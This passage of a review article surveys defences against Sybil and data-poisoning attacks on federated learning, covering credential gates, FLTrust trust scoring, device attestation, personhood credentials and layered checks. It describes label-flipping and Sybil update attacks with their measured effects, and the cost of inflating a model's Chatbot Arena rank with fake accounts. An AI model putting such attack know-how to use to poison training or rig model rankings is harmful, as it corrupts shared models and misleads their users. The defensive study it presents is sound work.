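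The program rejected all 15,785 entries that Sybils attempted during training. The model did as well as it would have without an attack, even when Sybils made up 60% of participants. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works.

A hospital with a valid credential can still poison its own updates. When the largest hospital flipped its labels, the gate with plain averaging scored 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480 in three runs. When the two largest flipped theirs, the scores were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Plain averaging gives large hospitals the most weight, so they do particular harm.

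Using the median after the gate solved both problems in these tests. It scored 0.894 with one dishonest hospital, 0.893 with two, and 0.893 against 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils. Because the gate excluded the Sybils, at most two attackers remained among ten hospitals, few enough for the median to handle.

The ledger added about 1% to training time on a local machine. At the prices the team assumed, fees on the public Ethereum network would be about $28 per round, or $2,800 for 100 rounds. On a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, 100 rounds would cost about $14. Ordinary digital certificates checked by the server would exclude Sybils just as well and cost almost nothing. But every hospital can inspect the ledger's record, which is useful if the hospitals don't trust whoever runs the server.

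All of this depends on the issuer being honest and keeping its signing key safe. If the issuer certified ten fictitious hospitals, the attacker would again control half the participants and the median would fail. The ledger would record who authorised them but wouldn't stop the attack.

The simulation was also small. Its ten hospitals were created by splitting one hospital system's records, the model had only 4,225 parameters, and each result came from three to five runs. The attacks were designed to damage the model generally rather than cause a chosen error. The team did not test credentialed hospitals that collude or exaggerate how many patients they have.

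### Comparing updates with trusted data

Hospitals already have licensing boards, but an app with open registration may have no suitable issuer. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use a small, clean dataset as the source of trust instead. The server holds this "root dataset" and trains the current model on it in each round, which produces an update $g_0$. It then gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score based on how closely its direction matches:

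$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

This is the cosine similarity, with negative values set to 0. The server rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0), one honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), and nine Sybils send (−10, 0). The Sybils' updates point in the opposite direction to the server's, so they score 0 and the combined update is the honest client's, (0.8, 0.6).

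FLTrust can tolerate a malicious majority because it compares each client with the server rather than with the other clients. Multiplying out the formula shows how far the combined update moves in the server's direction:

$$g \cdot g_0 = \lVert g_0 \rVert^2\,\frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

This is positive whenever any client has a positive score, whatever share of the clients are Sybils. The combined update also can't be longer than $g_0$. Cao, Fang and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. Their proof assumes that the training problem is simple and bowl-shaped, and that the clients' data and the root data come from the same source.

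Sybils can still do harm by pushing the model sideways. If the nine Sybils send (0.1, −0.995) instead, each scores 0.1 and the result is about (0.43, −0.24). The first parameter moves only about half as far as before, and the second moves the wrong way. More Sybils would do more harm, so limiting accounts is still useful.

With a root dataset of about 100 examples, FLTrust withstood attacks tailored to it when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. The root data alone would not have been enough. On one version of the handwritten digits task, a model trained only on that data misclassified 21% of images, compared with 5% when clients took part. Later evidence is mixed. PoisonedFL defeated FLTrust in its original tests but did far less damage in the 2026 retest on handwritten digits.

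The root data has to be clean and representative. Cao and colleagues tested the need for representative data on CIFAR-10 by drawing an increasing share of the root data from one of the ten classes, while 20% of clients ran an attack designed against FLTrust.

| Share of root data from one class | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
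| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

Using shopping records, Mouri and colleagues also found that a biased root dataset lowers accuracy and makes attacks more effective. *FoggyTrust* (2026) warns that FLTrust may give low trust scores to honest clients whose data differ from the server's. For example, a hospital that treats a rare disease might get a low score because the server's data include no patients with that disease.

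Some servers can easily obtain trusted data. Google had its employees type on Gboard to create clean examples. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider first trained its model on clean images, so it could keep 1,000 of them. Obtaining trusted data is harder for hospitals, because federated learning is meant to avoid creating a central set of representative patient records.

Two more recent methods differ in whether they need a trusted server. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) requires only an honest server with a trustworthy dataset and one honest client. Its method did better than the median and Krum against flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) removes the trusted server. Clients train detectors on a public dataset, vote to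 choose one, and then vote on which updates to accept. This requires an honest majority, so enough Sybils could choose the detector and approve their own updates.

### Proof of a genuine device

An app can also require each account to run on a real phone by using device attestation, which gives a server signed evidence about a device and its software. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the API helps a server check that a request comes from an unmodified app, installed from Google's store, on a certified Android device. Apple offers a similar service.

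*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes one way to use these services. On Android, the app creates a cryptographic key pair and includes the public key in its request to Google. The server accepts Google's result only if it contains the same key and confirms that the app and the device are genuine. This would stop an attacker from simply running hundreds of emulated phones on one computer.

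Device attestation doesn't show that each phone belongs to a different person or that its data is true. Simon Weckert's 99 phones could all have passed. Google says large-scale abusers also commonly generate valid attestation results on real devices and pass them to bots on emulators. It offers apps a count of each device's recent requests and a way to recognise devices they have flagged before, and advises against relying on attestation alone.

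Attestation can also cover the training process. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, record the steps of training in a protected part of the processor. The server rejects an update if the program didn't follow the expected steps or the data changed during training. This prevents an attacker from making up an update without training, as in the MPAF attack. But the method doesn't directly protect against physical attacks such as tampering with a sensor, and the server would probably accept an update from a hospital that mislabelled its scans before training.

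These checks exclude some honest people. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that, since May 2025, the strongest rating on newer versions of Android has required a security update from the past year. Google estimated this would reduce the number of strong ratings by about 14.5%. An app that requires the strongest rating therefore excludes people whose phones no longer get updates.

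People who install a different version of Android can also lose access. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that many such users could no longer open banking apps or X. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, argues that apps should use Android's hardware attestation directly, because they can then approve GrapheneOS too.

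Flagging devices also raises a privacy concern. Google stores an app's flags for a device on its own servers, and the flags remain after a factory reset. Google says its method preserves privacy, but someone who buys a second-hand phone could inherit the previous owner's record.

### Proof of a person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service. A service can recognise someone who returns or tries to open a second account, but it can't link that person to their accounts elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

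Requiring a credential issued once per person limits each person's accounts more directly than device attestation, since one person may own several phones. The limit still depends on how many issuers a service accepts. If it accepts three and each gives a person one credential, that person can open three accounts. A credential also doesn't show whether its holder submits data honestly.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes an identity check based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must provide by December 2026. A person proves to an issuer that they hold state identity data and receives a fixed number of anonymous tokens. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later. A website learns only that the visitor has a valid token.

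Today's wallets can't fully enforce the limit, because the issuer counts tokens by pseudonym and a user can delete a pseudonym, create another and collect more tokens. The design also has privacy gaps. A state that runs an issuer, or obtains its records, could learn who holds tokens and how often they collect them, though not which sites they visit. Websites still see the visitor's network address unless the visitor hides it.

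People without the required document can't take part in a system like this. Other systems scan faces or irises, which some people will refuse. Adler and colleagues list threats to fair access and free expression, and the power of issuers, among the main risks. Having several issuers gives people more choice but also lets each person hold more accounts.

People can also rent out their credentials. Idena, an early system, tested all its participants simultaneously, much as Douceur's analysis recommends, but Porcelli notes that "puppeteers" rented keys from people who had passed. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that guarantees of this kind hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

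Requiring credentials makes an attack more expensive even if attackers can rent them. In the earlier Chatbot Arena example, moving a model from fifth place to first took 2,060 accounts, which cost at most $1,030. If each account needed a different person's credential and people charged $10 to rent one, the credentials would cost $20,600. Stealing credentials might be cheaper, but it also harms their owners, who can't open their own accounts if the service allows only one per person.

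### How the layers fit together

Admission checks limit how many identities an attacker can have, the aggregation rule limits each identity's influence, and behavioural checks look for coordination among those admitted. The earlier norm-clipping example shows why a system may need all three.

Suppose 10,000 honest phones each send an update of length 1, with a component of 0.2 in the direction that improves the model. Together they move the model 2,000 in that direction. An attacker has $10,000 to spend on Sybils that push the other way. Assume the server clips every update to length 1, since without a limit on length a single Sybil could cancel all the honest updates.

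The attacker can afford 20,000 Sybils at 50 cents per account, but only 400 if each account needs its own $25 phone. The server can also require the Sybils' updates to be no more alike than honest ones, which have a cosine similarity of 0.04 in this example.

| Checks used with clipping | Sybils | Greatest push against the model | Remaining progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20,000 | −18,000 |
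| Similarity only | 20,000 | 4,002 | −2,002 |
| Devices only | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Devices and similarity | 400 | 82 | 1,918 |

The similarity check alone cuts the attackers' influence by four-fifths, but 20,000 Sybils can still reverse the training. The attackers can cancel a fifth of the training progress when only the device check is used, and about 4% when both checks are used.

Each layer also affects the others. A good admission check makes Sybils rarer, so a larger share of the phones that a behavioural check flags belong to honest participants. Giving flagged phones less weight then becomes safer than excluding them.

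Some behavioural checks also need a credential that lets the server link a client's updates over time. FoolsGold's full version adds up each client's past updates, and reputation systems also need a history. Porcelli's tokens don't let a website link two visits, so a server that used them couldn't build that history. Cars that keep changing certificates create the same problem. The pseudonyms that Adler and colleagues describe suit a learning system better, because a person keeps the same name within one service. The server can then compare that person's updates without learning who they are or what they do elsewhere.
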